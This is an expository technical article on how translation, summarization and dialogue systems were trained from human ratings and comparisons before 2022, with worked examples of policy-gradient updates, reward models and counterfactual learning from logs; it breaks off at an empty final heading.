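# Human-feedback learning for translation, summarization and dialogue outside OpenAI before 2022

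## What learning from human feedback meant before 2022

Learning from human feedback means training a text-generating system on people's judgments of what it writes. People react to the system's texts with a star rating, a vote, a click or an annoyed reply, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to produce more of the kind of text they liked. The method is best known today from chat assistants, but between about 2015 and 2021, university groups and companies such as eBay, Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook were already using it for machine translation, summarization and dialogue.

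Much of the translation work came from Heidelberg University, where Julia Kreutzer, Artem Sokolov and Stefan Riezler studied learning from scores on single translations. Kreutzer and Riezler later worked with eBay on its product titles. Khanh Nguyen, Hal Daumé III and Jordan Boyd-Graber also studied learning from such scores at the University of Maryland. *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of the field by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023), covers work on summarization by Gao and colleagues (2018) and Böhm and colleagues (2019), and on dialogue by Li and colleagues (2017), Hancock and colleagues (2019) and Jaques and colleagues (2019).

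### Sequence-to-sequence models and their references

The typical system of the period was a sequence-to-sequence model, a neural network that maps one string of words to another: a German sentence to an English one, an article to its summary, a conversation so far to the next reply. Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, describes the usual design. An encoder reads the source text and turns it into vectors of numbers. A decoder then writes the output one word at a time. At each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. The decoder picks a word, takes that word as context for the next step, and stops when it picks an end-of-sentence symbol. (In practice the units are often pieces of words.) The probability of a whole output y for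 a source x is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems on rewards, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next action. Here the action is the choice of a word, so researchers in this literature call the text-generating model the policy.

Ordinary training needs references, which are translations or summaries written by people. Maximum likelihood estimation adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of each reference given its source. If a model gives the words of a three-word reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, the whole reference has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16, and training raises all three word probabilities.

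Researchers also use references to score outputs. BLEU, the usual automatic score for translation, measures what share of the output's words and short word sequences also occur in a reference, and it penalizes outputs that are too short. ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), a similar score for summaries, puts more weight on how much of the reference appears in the output. *ROUGE* (2004), the paper that introduced it, defines four variants that count overlapping word sequences and word pairs in different ways.

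Both scores are quick to compute, but a wrong translation can easily score higher than a fair one. For example, if the reference is "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital", the output "Violent storm above the capital" is a fair translation but shares only two of its five words and one of its four adjacent word pairs with the reference. The output "Heavy thunderstorm over the village" gets the location wrong but shares four of five words and three of four pairs.

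### Why researchers wanted ratings

The common argument for learning from human feedback was cost. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, point out that a bilingual reader can rate a translation much faster than produce one. Ratings from non-experts, who may not know both languages, are cheaper still, and a platform with many users can collect them for free. Facebook, for instance, let its users rate machine translations from one to five stars. Researchers hoped such ratings could improve systems in languages and subject areas for which nobody would pay for professional translations.

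This kind of feedback is a weaker signal, because a rating of two stars does not show where the mistake is or what the right words would have been. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, say that the quantity of feedback has to make up for its weakness. They add that human scores are inconsistent, because a sentence has many correct translations and people judge each of them differently.

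A separate argument concerns quality, and it would hold even if references were free. Maximum likelihood rewards resemblance to a human text, which only loosely matches what readers want. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI paper by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), gives the clearest list of reasons. The training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless synonym, since both depart from the reference. It also pushes the model to imitate every human example in the data, including the bad ones.

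Stahlberg also describes a problem that he credits to earlier work by Ranzato and colleagues. During training the decoder is given the correct preceding words, but in use it is given its own, so it doesn't learn from its own mistakes during training. This problem is called exposure bias. Training on sampled outputs removes it because the model learns from text it generated. Some researchers did this with BLEU or ROUGE as the reward, but that still requires a reference for every source and inherits the faults of the score.

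### Kinds of feedback

Bandit feedback is a score on one output, with no correct answer and no score for any alternative. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, trace the name to "one-armed bandit" slot machines, where a player who pulls one arm sees only what that arm pays. In translation, each possible output is an arm. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a sentence of twenty words with a vocabulary of 50,000 allows roughly 10⁹⁴ outputs, of which the system can test only one. The learner therefore has to divide its attempts between outputs it predicts will score well and outputs it has not tried, a trade-off known as exploitation against exploration.

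Feedback can also be explicit or implicit. Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgment, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up or a choice between two outputs. Researchers infer implicit feedback from behavior, such as whether a shopper clicks on a translated product title, whether a chat partner's next message sounds pleased, or how long the conversation lasts. Implicit signals are plentiful and require no effort from the user, but someone must decide what they mean, since a shopper may click on a product because of its translated title or because of its price.

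Explicit judgments are mainly ratings, which score a single output on a scale, and pairwise comparisons, in which a rater judges which of two outputs for the same input is better. The Heidelberg group counts comparisons as bandit feedback too, because the rater still doesn't supply a correct answer.

The last distinction is between online and offline learning. In online learning, the model shows a person an output, receives feedback, and updates its parameters before moving on to the next input. Offline learning uses a fixed log of past outputs and the feedback on them, and shows people nothing new during training. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018), based on work with eBay, explains that companies prefer offline learning because they want to test updates before customers see them and don't want to show customers bad translations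 for the sake of exploration. For the same reasons, a commercial system normally displays only the translation it ranks highest. Logging only that output and its feedback is called deterministic logging, and it provides no direct evidence about how users would rate the alternatives.

### One step of policy-gradient learning

The aim of reinforcement learning in this setting is to maximize the expected reward, which is the average score of the outputs the model would produce, weighted by their probabilities. A policy gradient is a way of moving towards that aim with only one scored sample at a time. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that a model can choose among just three translations of a sentence and has one logit for each. Translation A has probability 0.5 and would score 0.6 with a human rater, B has probability 0.3 and would score 0.9, and C has probability 0.2 and would score 0.2.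 The expected reward is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.61.

The model now samples a translation and happens to draw B. The rater gives it 0.9. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, here the expected reward, and gets 0.9 − 0.61 = +0.29. This difference is the advantage, and its sign determines whether B becomes more or less likely. For a softmax, the logarithm of the probability of the sampled output changes with each logit at a simple rate: one minus the probability for the sampled output's own logit, and minus the probability for every other logit. The update is therefore

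change in a logit = learning rate × advantage × (1 if sampled, otherwise 0, minus its probability).

With a learning rate of 1 the step looks like this:

| Translation | Probability before | Calculation | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.29 × (0 − 0.5) | −0.145 | 0.44 |
| B (sampled) | 0.30 | 0.29 × (1 − 0.3) | +0.203 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.29 × (0 − 0.2) | −0.058 | 0.19 |

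The expected reward rises from 0.61 to about 0.635. Translation A loses more probability than C, although A is the better of the two, because the algorithm has no score for either and takes more from the one that was more probable. Other draws correct this on average. If the model had sampled C, the advantage would have been −0.41, and the logits of A, B and C would have moved by +0.205, +0.123 and −0.328. Averaged over all possible draws, the logit of A hardly moves (−0.005), that of B rises by 0.087 and that of C falls by 0.082.

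Without the baseline, a draw of C would multiply the raw score of 0.2 by 0.8 and raise the logit of the worst translation by 0.16. Subtracting the baseline removes much of the noise without changing the average direction. A real learner doesn't have most of the scores, so it has to estimate the expected reward. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler describe the simplest estimate, the running average of past scores. Nguyen and colleagues train a second network, a critic, to predict the final score from the source and the words written so far.

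Real models assign logits to each possible next word, not to whole sentences. A sentence's log-probability is the sum of its words' log-probabilities, so the same rule applies at every position. With a running-average baseline, the update reinforces every word of a well-rated translation with equal weight, including the wrong ones.

A policy-gradient step treats the model's own output as a reference and weights it by the advantage, which can be negative. A cruder alternative is to keep the outputs that people rated highly, discard the rest, and run ordinary maximum likelihood training on those kept. Fernandes and colleagues call this feedback-based imitation learning, but note that the discarded outputs may also contain useful information.

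### Reward models and pairwise comparisons

People can rate hundreds or thousands of outputs in a reasonable time, but a translation model trains on millions of sentences. A reward model, which several early papers call a reward estimator, is a second network that takes a source and an output and predicts the score a person would give. Once trained, it can score as many new outputs as the policy produces, so reinforcement learning can explore outputs outside the fixed log of human judgments.

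When the judgments are ratings, training the reward model is a regression problem in which the algorithm minimizes the average squared difference between predicted and actual scores. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler first standardize each rater's scores to correct for people who are habitually generous or harsh, then average across raters and rescale the result to between 0 and 1.

Comparisons contain no score to regress on, and here researchers turned to a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) explains, the general problem is to rank items when the only evidence is which of two won each contest. The model gives every item a hidden score r and sets the probability that one beats the other to

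P(y¹ preferred to y²) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

If a reward model gives one summary a score of 1.2 and another 0.4, the exponentials of the scores are about 3.32 and 1.49, and the predicted probability that a person prefers the first summary is 3.32 / 4.81, or about 0.69. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the rater's actual choice. In this example, the loss is about 0.37 if the rater picks the first summary. If the rater picks the second, the loss is about 1.17 and the update moves the two scores closer together.

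The formula depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 5.2 and 4.4 would give the same 0.69, so a comparison doesn't show whether both summaries were good or both were poor.

### The KL penalty and the assistant recipe

A reward model is reliable, at best, on texts like those that people judged. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest, and it can find odd texts that the reward model overrates and a person would reject. Fernandes and colleagues call this overoptimization. A common safeguard is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Stiennon and colleagues write the penalized reward as

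R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log[ p_new(y | x) / p_start(y | x) ],

where p_start is the model before reinforcement learning, p_new is the model in training and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has doubled the probability of translation B from 0.3 to 0.6 and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07, and a reward of 0.9 shrinks to 0.83. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the term. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single type of output, and it keeps the policy close to texts that the reward model has seen.

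The procedure that later became standard for assistants combines several of these parts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it at OpenAI to GPT-3, a large language model already trained to predict internet text. They first fine-tuned the model by supervised learning on demonstrations, which are answers that hired labelers wrote to a wide range of prompts. They then had labelers rank several of the model's outputs for each prompt, and trained a reward model on the resulting pairwise comparisons. Finally, they trained the fine-tuned model against that reward model using PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, with a KL penalty for moving away from its starting point.

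## Theory: learning from one score per output

The Heidelberg work on learning from single scores began with statistical machine translation, the technology that neural networks later replaced. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, a paper first presented in 2015, set out the basic procedure. They called it bandit structured prediction because the system predicts a structure made of many interdependent parts, such as a sentence, and gets bandit feedback on it. Learning proceeds in rounds:

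1. An input arrives, for example a French sentence.
2. The system samples one output from its current probabilities and shows it.
3. The user returns one number, a loss between 0 (perfect) and 1 (useless).
4. The system adjusts its parameters and moves on to the next input.

This protocol doesn't require a reference translation, so the user can give zero loss to several different translations of the same sentence. Sampling also provides exploration, because the system mostly shows outputs that are likely under its current model and occasionally shows less likely ones.

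Amazon and Heidelberg University later turned the protocol into a public competition. *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017) describes a web service that released each German sentence only after the competitor had submitted a translation of the previous one. The service returned a single score for each translation, computed from a hidden reference, and did not allow a second attempt.

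### Three objectives and their updates

The early systems were log-linear models. Such a model describes each candidate translation y of a source x by a list of numerical features φ(x, y), such as the phrase translations it uses and its fluency score. The model multiplies the features by learned weights w, and a softmax turns the totals into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(w · φ(x, y)) / (sum of the same expression over all candidates).

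The basic objective is to minimize the expected loss, which is the same as maximizing the expected reward if the reward is one minus the loss. After sampling an output ỹ with loss Δ(ỹ), the algorithm makes the update

w ← w − γ × Δ(ỹ) × (φ(x, ỹ) − φ̄(x)),

where γ is the learning rate and φ̄(x) is the average feature vector over all candidates, weighted by their current probabilities. The update moves the weights away from whatever distinguishes the sampled output from the average one, and the step grows with the loss. A perfect output causes no change at all.

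In the earlier example, translations A, B and C had probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2, so their losses are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.8. B is the best of the three, but sampling it lowers its logit by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 because its loss is above zero. Sampling A raises B's logit by 0.12, and sampling C raises it by 0.24. Averaged over all draws, B's logit rises by 0.087, the same as in the reward-based version.

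Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Structured Predictors from Bandit Feedback for Interactive NLP*, added two more objectives, one chosen for easier feedback and one for faster learning. Pairwise preference learning asks the user which of two outputs is better, on the view that people find comparisons easier than numerical grades. The model draws one output yᵢ in the usual way and the other, yⱼ, from a copy of itself with all weights negated, which makes unlikely outputs likely. In the example, the negated copy would draw A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.19, 0.32 and 0.48. The update has the same form as before, with the difference between the two feature vectors in place of a single one:

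w ← w − γ × Δ(yᵢ, yⱼ) × (φ(x, yᵢ) − φ(x, yⱼ) − average difference).

In the binary version, Δ is 1 if the user prefers yⱼ and 0 otherwise, so the model changes only when the user contradicts its ranking. A continuous version uses the difference between the two losses as the size of the correction. Unlike the Bradley–Terry approach, this method uses comparisons to update the translation system directly, without a reward model.

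The cross-entropy objective replaces the loss with a gain, g = 1 − Δ, and minimizes the sum of −g(y) × log p(y | x) over all outputs. For a log-linear model this function is convex, meaning that it has no local minimum other than the global one. The expected loss is not convex. The update is

w ← w + γ × (g(ỹ) / p(ỹ | x)) × (φ(x, ỹ) − φ̄(x)).

The division by p(ỹ | x) is necessary because the objective weights all outputs by their gain, while the model samples them according to its own probabilities. It also makes learning unstable, since an output with a gain of 0.5 and a probability of 0.001 gets a multiplier of 500. The researchers therefore clipped small probabilities, raising any below a threshold (0.005 in their translation experiment) to that threshold. This limits the multiplier but introduces a bias, because outputs rarer than the threshold then count for less than their gain.

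Cross-entropy also has a different optimum from expected loss, which is lowest when all the probability is on the best translation, B. Cross-entropy is lowest when the probabilities are proportional to the gains, or about 0.35 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.12 for C in the example. With a realistic number of possible sentences, a fully flexible model that minimized cross-entropy would spread much of its probability over mediocre ones.

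### What the convergence results guarantee

Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy proved that the algorithm converges for the expected loss under mild conditions. Inputs must be drawn independently from one fixed distribution, features must be bounded, losses must lie between 0 and 1, and the learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace, for instance as 1/t in round t. The key step in the proof shows that the update, averaged over random inputs and outputs, equals the true gradient, so the steps are correct on average even though individual ones may go in the wrong direction. Because the objective covers the whole distribution of inputs, the result applies to unseen sentences from that distribution, not only to the training data.

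The algorithm converges to a critical point, where the gradient is zero. With a non-convex objective this may be a poor local optimum, and the theorem gives no bound on how far it is from the best possible system. According to the paper, learning from partial feedback should not be expected to beat training on references, and the method is for situations where references are unavailable.

*Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2016) added rates of convergence. For expected loss and pairwise preferences, the number of rounds needed to bring the average squared length of the gradient below ε grows as 1/ε². For cross-entropy with a small penalty on large weights, the number needed to bring the objective within ε of its minimum grows as 1/ε at best. Making the tolerance ten times stricter therefore takes a hundred times as many rounds in the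 first case and, at best, ten times as many in the second, though the two tolerances measure different things.

In the researchers' simulations, pairwise learning needed the fewest rounds despite its theoretical disadvantage. The formulas leave out constants, which reversed the prediction here. The required number of rounds also grows with the variance of the update, which the researchers measured on a translation task at about 35 for cross-entropy, 0.0003 for expected loss and 0.00004 for binary pairwise preferences.

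All three objectives have the advantage that their rates don't depend on the number of weights. Dueling bandits, an alternative, nudges all the weights in a random direction and keeps the change if the user prefers the resulting output. It works with any system, but it needs two judged outputs per round, and the known rates for methods that explore by random nudges get worse in proportion to the number of weights. The translation system in these experiments had about 200,000 active features.

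The Heidelberg papers prove only eventual convergence, so their guarantees don't cover the quality of the translations that users see along the way. Bandit theory normally bounds regret, the reward lost during learning compared with the best fixed choice. The shared task did measure regret, by comparing each competitor's scores with those of a system trained on references from the same domain. The theorems also give no rule for when to stop. In practice, the researchers kept the version that scored best on a development set, which required references. The theorems apply to whatever score the user supplies, so if users give high scores for reasons unrelated to the translation, the algorithm will optimize for those reasons.

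### From linear models to neural networks

In a log-linear model, the difference φ(x, ỹ) − φ̄(x) is the gradient of log p(ỹ | x), the direction in weight space that most increases the sampled output's log-probability. A neural network has no fixed feature vector, but it does have such a gradient, and the standard training software computes it. Kreutzer and colleagues made this substitution in 2017. The expected-loss update becomes

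θ ← θ − γ × Δ(ỹ) × ∇ log p(ỹ | x),

where θ stands for all the network's parameters and ∇ for the gradient. This is REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm from 1992. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) restates it alongside the methods used for large language models and finds no marked algorithmic difference between them. That holds for the gradient step, but the 2017 algorithm used no reward model and no KL penalty.

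Pairwise learning was harder to transfer to neural decoders, which assign probabilities word by word. A log-linear model can draw whole sentences in reversed order of preference, but a neural decoder that negates its logits at every step produces a string of the least likely words, neither fluent nor related to the source. The researchers instead picked one position at random, drew only that word from the negated distribution, and drew the rest normally. This produced a slightly damaged translation, so the user's comparison mostly concerned the damage.

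The 2017 paper has no neural version of the cross-entropy objective, whose main advantage, convexity, would be lost in a neural network. It also gives no convergence proof for neural networks and requires only that the update be correct on average. Learning had to start from a model trained on references from another subject area. An untrained network's probabilities are nearly uniform over the vocabulary, so its outputs would be random words, and it would learn little from users' scores.

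### Why a baseline lowers variance

An update can be correct on average and still be too noisy to use. Statisticians reduce such noise with a control variate, a second random quantity that moves with the first and has a known average. If X is the noisy update and Y the control variate, then

Var(X − cY) = Var(X) + c² Var(Y) − 2c Cov(X, Y).

The variance falls whenever 2c Cov(X, Y) exceeds c² Var(Y), and it is lowest at c = Cov(X, Y) / Var(Y). For a policy gradient, a convenient Y is the gradient ∇ log p(ỹ | x) without the reward. Its average is always zero because probabilities sum to one, so any increase in one output's probability is offset by decreases in others. Subtracting a multiple of it therefore doesn't change the average update, as long as the multiplier doesn't depend on the sampled output.

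With raw rewards, drawing A, B or C changes the logit of translation B by −0.18, +0.63 or −0.06, respectively. With the expected reward of 0.61 as the baseline, the changes are +0.003, +0.203 and +0.123. The expected change is 0.087 in both cases, but the baseline reduces the variance from about 0.128 to 0.008. The changes vary more with raw rewards mainly because each update raises the logit of whichever translation the model samples, as in the earlier draw of C.

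The best multiplier differs slightly from the average reward. For this logit the formula gives 0.78, which would cut the variance further, to 0.002. Kreutzer and colleagues also tried the more exact method of estimating a separate multiplier for every parameter, but in their simulations it changed little, while the plain running average added about one BLEU point. They suggest that baselines also help by making the updates smaller, because theoretical work by others links smaller gradients to better performance on unseen data.

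### Learning from a deterministic log

The methods so far assume that the system can show users experimental translations. *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) instead studies learning from the logs that a commercial system already has. This is called counterfactual learning because it involves estimating what scores a new system would have received if it had chosen the translations in place of the old system.

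If the old system chose at random with known probabilities, there is a standard answer. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015), for instance, proves bounds on the error of systems trained from such logs. The basic tool is inverse propensity scoring, which multiplies each logged reward by an importance weight, the new system's probability for that output divided by the old system's. Suppose the old system had shown A, B and C in proportion to their probabilities, so that ten showings gave five of A, three of B and two of C. A new system would show them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The importance weights are then 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for A, 0.6/0.3 = 2 for B and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for C, and the estimate is

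(5 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.9 × 2 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.74,

which is exactly the new system's expected reward. Even in this favorable setting the method is delicate. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) warns that it needs accurate records of the old probabilities, and that its variance grows roughly with the range of their inverses.

A commercial translation system would have shown A, its top choice, all ten times. The old probability is then 1 for A and 0 for B and C. The log therefore has no rewards for B and C, and no weight can make up for the missing rewards. According to earlier theory cited by Lawrence and colleagues, learning from such a log is impossible in general.

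They argue that translation is an exception because sentences share parts. The same French word is translated into different English words depending on its context, and the same English phrase appears in many outputs. Across a large log, users therefore score alternative translations of a word, although they never see two translations of the same sentence. A study of online advertising had similarly reported that variation among users and pages provided enough exploration. For translation, this remained a conjecture, and the group's later theoretical paper did not analyze it.

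### Deterministic propensity matching

With no usable importance weights, the simplest option is to set the old probability to 1 and average what remains:

V = (1/n) × Σ rₜ × p(yₜ | xₜ),

where rₜ is the reward of logged output yₜ and the sum runs over the n entries in the log. The researchers called this deterministic propensity matching. As an estimate it is badly biased. With a log that contains only A, it values the new system above at 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and a system that always shows A at 0.6, although the true values are 0.74 and 0.6.

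When used as a training objective, it can also increase without the model getting any better at telling good translations from poor ones. Suppose the log contains translations of two different sentences, a good one with reward 0.9 and a poor one with reward 0.2, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. The objective is (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.10. If training doubles both probabilities, the objective doubles to 0.20. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, prove more generally that if all rewards are positive, the objective reaches its maximum when every logged output has probability 1. If the log is deterministic, a model that reaches this maximum copies the old system.

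The remedy is to divide by the probabilities of the logged outputs, so that they compete with one another. In the eBay study, Kreutzer and colleagues used this version on mini-batches, the small groups of examples that a network processes together. They replaced each probability with its share of the batch total:

V = (1/n) × Σ rₜ × p̄ₜ, where p̄ₜ = p(yₜ | xₜ) / (sum of the logged outputs' probabilities in the batch).

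The two translations now have shares of 2/3 and 1/3, and the objective is (0.9 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3) / 2 = 0.33. Doubling both probabilities leaves the shares, and so the objective, unchanged. (The original formula of Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler gives 0.67 because it doesn't divide by the number of examples again, but this constant factor doesn't affect where the maximum lies.)

| Change to the model | Good translation | Poor translation | Plain objective | Normalized objective |
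|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Both probabilities doubled | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Only the poor translation doubled | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Both raised to certainty | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Poor translation removed | 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Poor removed, good almost removed | 0.001 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.45 |

The gradient of the plain objective raises the probability of every logged output with a positive reward. The gradient of the normalized objective with respect to each output's log-probability is proportional to p̄ₜ × (rₜ − r̄), where r̄ is the batch's average reward weighted by the shares. In the example r̄ is 0.67, so the good translation becomes more likely and the poor one less likely. Normalization thus acts as a baseline, since it subtracts r̄ from each reward. *Boosted Off-Policy Learning* (2022) credits the same insight to BanditNet, a 2018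 method that replaces the division with a constant shift in the rewards.

The last row of the table shows the remaining problem. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler prove that the normalized objective reaches its maximum once every output below the top reward has probability zero and at least one top-rated output has nonzero probability. A translation with a reward of 0.85 would need to have probability zero if another had 0.9, and the best translation need not become likely. The probability taken from logged outputs may go to translations that are worse than the logged ones. Stopping training early prevents the model from reaching this extreme but doesn't control where the probability goes.

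*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes the same fault in recommender systems. If the old system could have shown every output, the importance weights average 1 in expectation, and dividing by their average does little harm. If some outputs could never appear in the log, the weights no longer average 1 in expectation, and a training algorithm can raise the estimate by moving probability away from the logged data.

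### Normalizing over a small batch

The original method normalizes probabilities over the whole log, so a neural model would have to recompute the probability of every logged translation after each update. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler call this a memory bottleneck. The experiments with log-linear models used batches of 10,000 or 30,000 examples, and the researchers cautioned that smaller batches might make the normalization unreliable. Neural systems of the time trained on far smaller batches, such as the 20 sentences used in the 2017 neural experiments.

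In a small batch, whether a translation becomes more or less probable depends on the other examples in the batch. A translation with a reward of 0.5 becomes more probable if the others scored 0.2 and less probable if they scored 0.9, so the model can learn to favor a poor translation or avoid a good one. With a single example, the share is always 1, so the objective is the logged reward, which is constant, and the model learns nothing. Averaging over many batches doesn't fully fix this, because an average of ratios is not the ratio of the averages.

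The shares also favor short translations, because they are computed by comparing probabilities across different sentences. A twenty-word translation whose words each have probability 0.8 has a total probability of about 0.01, while a two-word translation with the same probability per word has 0.64 and would get a far larger share of the batch. The eBay version corrects for this by using the geometric mean of the word probabilities, which is 0.8 in both cases.

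The batch problem had a partial solution by 2018. In *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, Lawrence and Riezler (2018) say the key challenge for neural models is to find a reweighting that avoids the degenerate solutions and still works with small-batch training. BanditNet's constant shift also avoids summing over the log, since each example contributes separately. Neither approach provides information about translations that users never saw.

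### The doubly controlled objective

To cover those translations, Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler added a reward model trained on the log. Their doubly controlled objective averages the following expression over the logged sentences:

(rₜ − c × r̂ₜ) × p̄ₜ + c × Σ r̂(xₜ, y) × p(y | xₜ).

Here r̂ₜ is the predicted reward for the logged translation. The sum, taken over all possible translations y of the sentence, is the reward that the new system would receive if the predictions were right. The part before it corrects the predictions for logged translations, using the difference between actual and predicted reward. The name refers to the two control variates, the normalization and the reward model. The best constant c follows from the same covariance formula as the best baseline, but the eBay study found that setting it to 1 worked as well.

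Suppose the reward model correctly predicts 0.2 for the poor logged translation, and predicts 0.7 and 0.1 for two translations that no user has seen. If training moves a probability of 0.1 from the logged translation to the one with a predicted reward of 0.7, the sum rises by 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.05. If the probability goes to the one with a predicted reward of 0.1 instead, the sum falls by 0.01. The objective now determines where the freed probability should go, which is why Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler conclude that it solves the problem.

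Their conclusion depends on the reward model being accurate for unseen translations. The method derives from doubly robust estimation, which is accurate on average if either the old system's recorded probabilities or the reward model is correct. With a deterministic log, the recorded probabilities can't make up for a wrong reward model, because the correction term applies only to the translation that was shown. If the reward model wrongly predicts 0.7 for a bad translation that was not shown, the log has no score for that translation to correct the error, and training makes it more likely.

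The eBay version made two further compromises. The researchers sampled five translations per sentence, because a neural system can't sum over all possible translations. They also subtracted the average logged reward, rather than the prediction r̂ₜ, from rₜ, because they found running-average baselines especially helpful with noisy rewards and weak reward models, so the logged scores no longer corrected the reward model's errors directly. In simulations with log-linear models, the original doubly controlled objective had gained up to two BLEU points, but neither estimator produced a significant improvement on eBay's real star ratings.

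## Simulation: translation trained on artificial ratings

Many early experiments on learning from ratings had no human raters. Researchers took sentences with reference translations, hid the references from the learning system, and used them to compute a score for each translation the system proposed. This let them compare algorithms on hundreds of thousands of ratings without paying for any. Other researchers of the period also computed rewards from references, but they did so to train directly on the evaluation score, not to imitate users (Kreutzer 2020, *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation*).

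### Adapting a system to a new subject

In 2017, Kreutzer and colleagues used simulated ratings to adapt a French-English system to new subject areas. They first trained it on references, using 1.6 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament. It then learned from scores alone, on either 40,000 sentences of news commentary or 153,000 sentences from TED talks.

The score was gGLEU, a variant of BLEU for single sentences. It counts the word sequences that the output shares with the reference and divides by the number of sequences in the longer text. A user simulated this way has the same weakness as BLEU. In the thunderstorm example, the translation with the wrong location shares 10 of 14 sequences of up to four words with the reference and scores 0.71, while the fair translation shares 3 and scores 0.21.

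On news commentary, learning from scores raised BLEU (here on a scale from 0 to 100) from 27.2 to 31.3. Training the original system on the news references instead raised it to 33.3, so learning from scores achieved about two thirds of that gain. On TED talks, learning from scores raised BLEU from 24.4 to 30.2, compared with 32.8 for a system trained from scratch on the TED references. On parliamentary text, the original system's subject, the system adapted to news with scores lost about two BLEU points, while the one trained on news references lost almost five.

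These gains took a lot of feedback. The best news system had received about 755,000 scores for 40,000 sentences, or roughly 19 per sentence. Real users would have had to rate translations of the same sentence many times.

Pairwise preferences did much worse, adding 1.4 to 1.8 points on news commentary and nothing significant on TED talks, possibly because the sampling method described earlier slightly damaged the second translation of each pair.

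### An actor and a critic

The best of these systems compared each score with a running average of past scores. That baseline is crude, because a score of 0.4 may be excellent for a difficult sentence and poor for an easy one. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the average with the predictions of their critic, the second network mentioned earlier. In their algorithm, advantage actor-critic, the translation system is the actor. Each round follows the usual bandit protocol until the simulated rater returns one score, R, for the sampled translation. The algorithm then makes two updates:

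1. For each word, it computes the advantage as R minus the critic's prediction just before that word, and changes the word's probability accordingly.
2. It adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between the critic's predictions and R.

Suppose the actor produces "Heavy thunderstorm over the village" and the rater gives it 0.60:

| Word | Prediction before the word | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
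| Heavy | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| thunderstorm | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| over | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| the | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| village | 0.70 | −0.10 |

The wrong word gets the largest penalty because the critic had predicted a good ending. The correct words "over" and "the" also lose some probability because the final score fell short of the prediction. Samples that end well correct this on average.

Nguyen and colleagues had first tried a different critic, adapted from earlier work by Bahdanau and colleagues. It estimated the expected final score for each of the 50,000 possible next words at every position. In principle this is more informative, because the algorithm can update all the words at once and not only the one it sampled, but they couldn't get reasonable results with it.

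They attribute the failure partly to differences between the two settings. Bahdanau's critic was given the reference translation during training and received a reward after every word. A critic trained on ratings has no reference and receives a single reward when the translation is complete. Bahdanau and colleagues had also reported worse results when they delayed the reward.

The other problem was the size of the vocabulary. A critic that scores every word has almost no data on words the system rarely picks, and it often overestimates their scores. The update uses those estimates directly, so it can make a word more likely just because its estimate was too high.

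A critic that scores only the state (the source and the words generated so far) avoids most of this. Its prediction is an average over possible next words, weighted by their probabilities, so rare words hardly affect it. The critic also has far fewer parameters to learn. Like the baselines in the previous section, it leaves the average direction of the updates unchanged, even when its predictions are wrong.

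### Imperfect ratings

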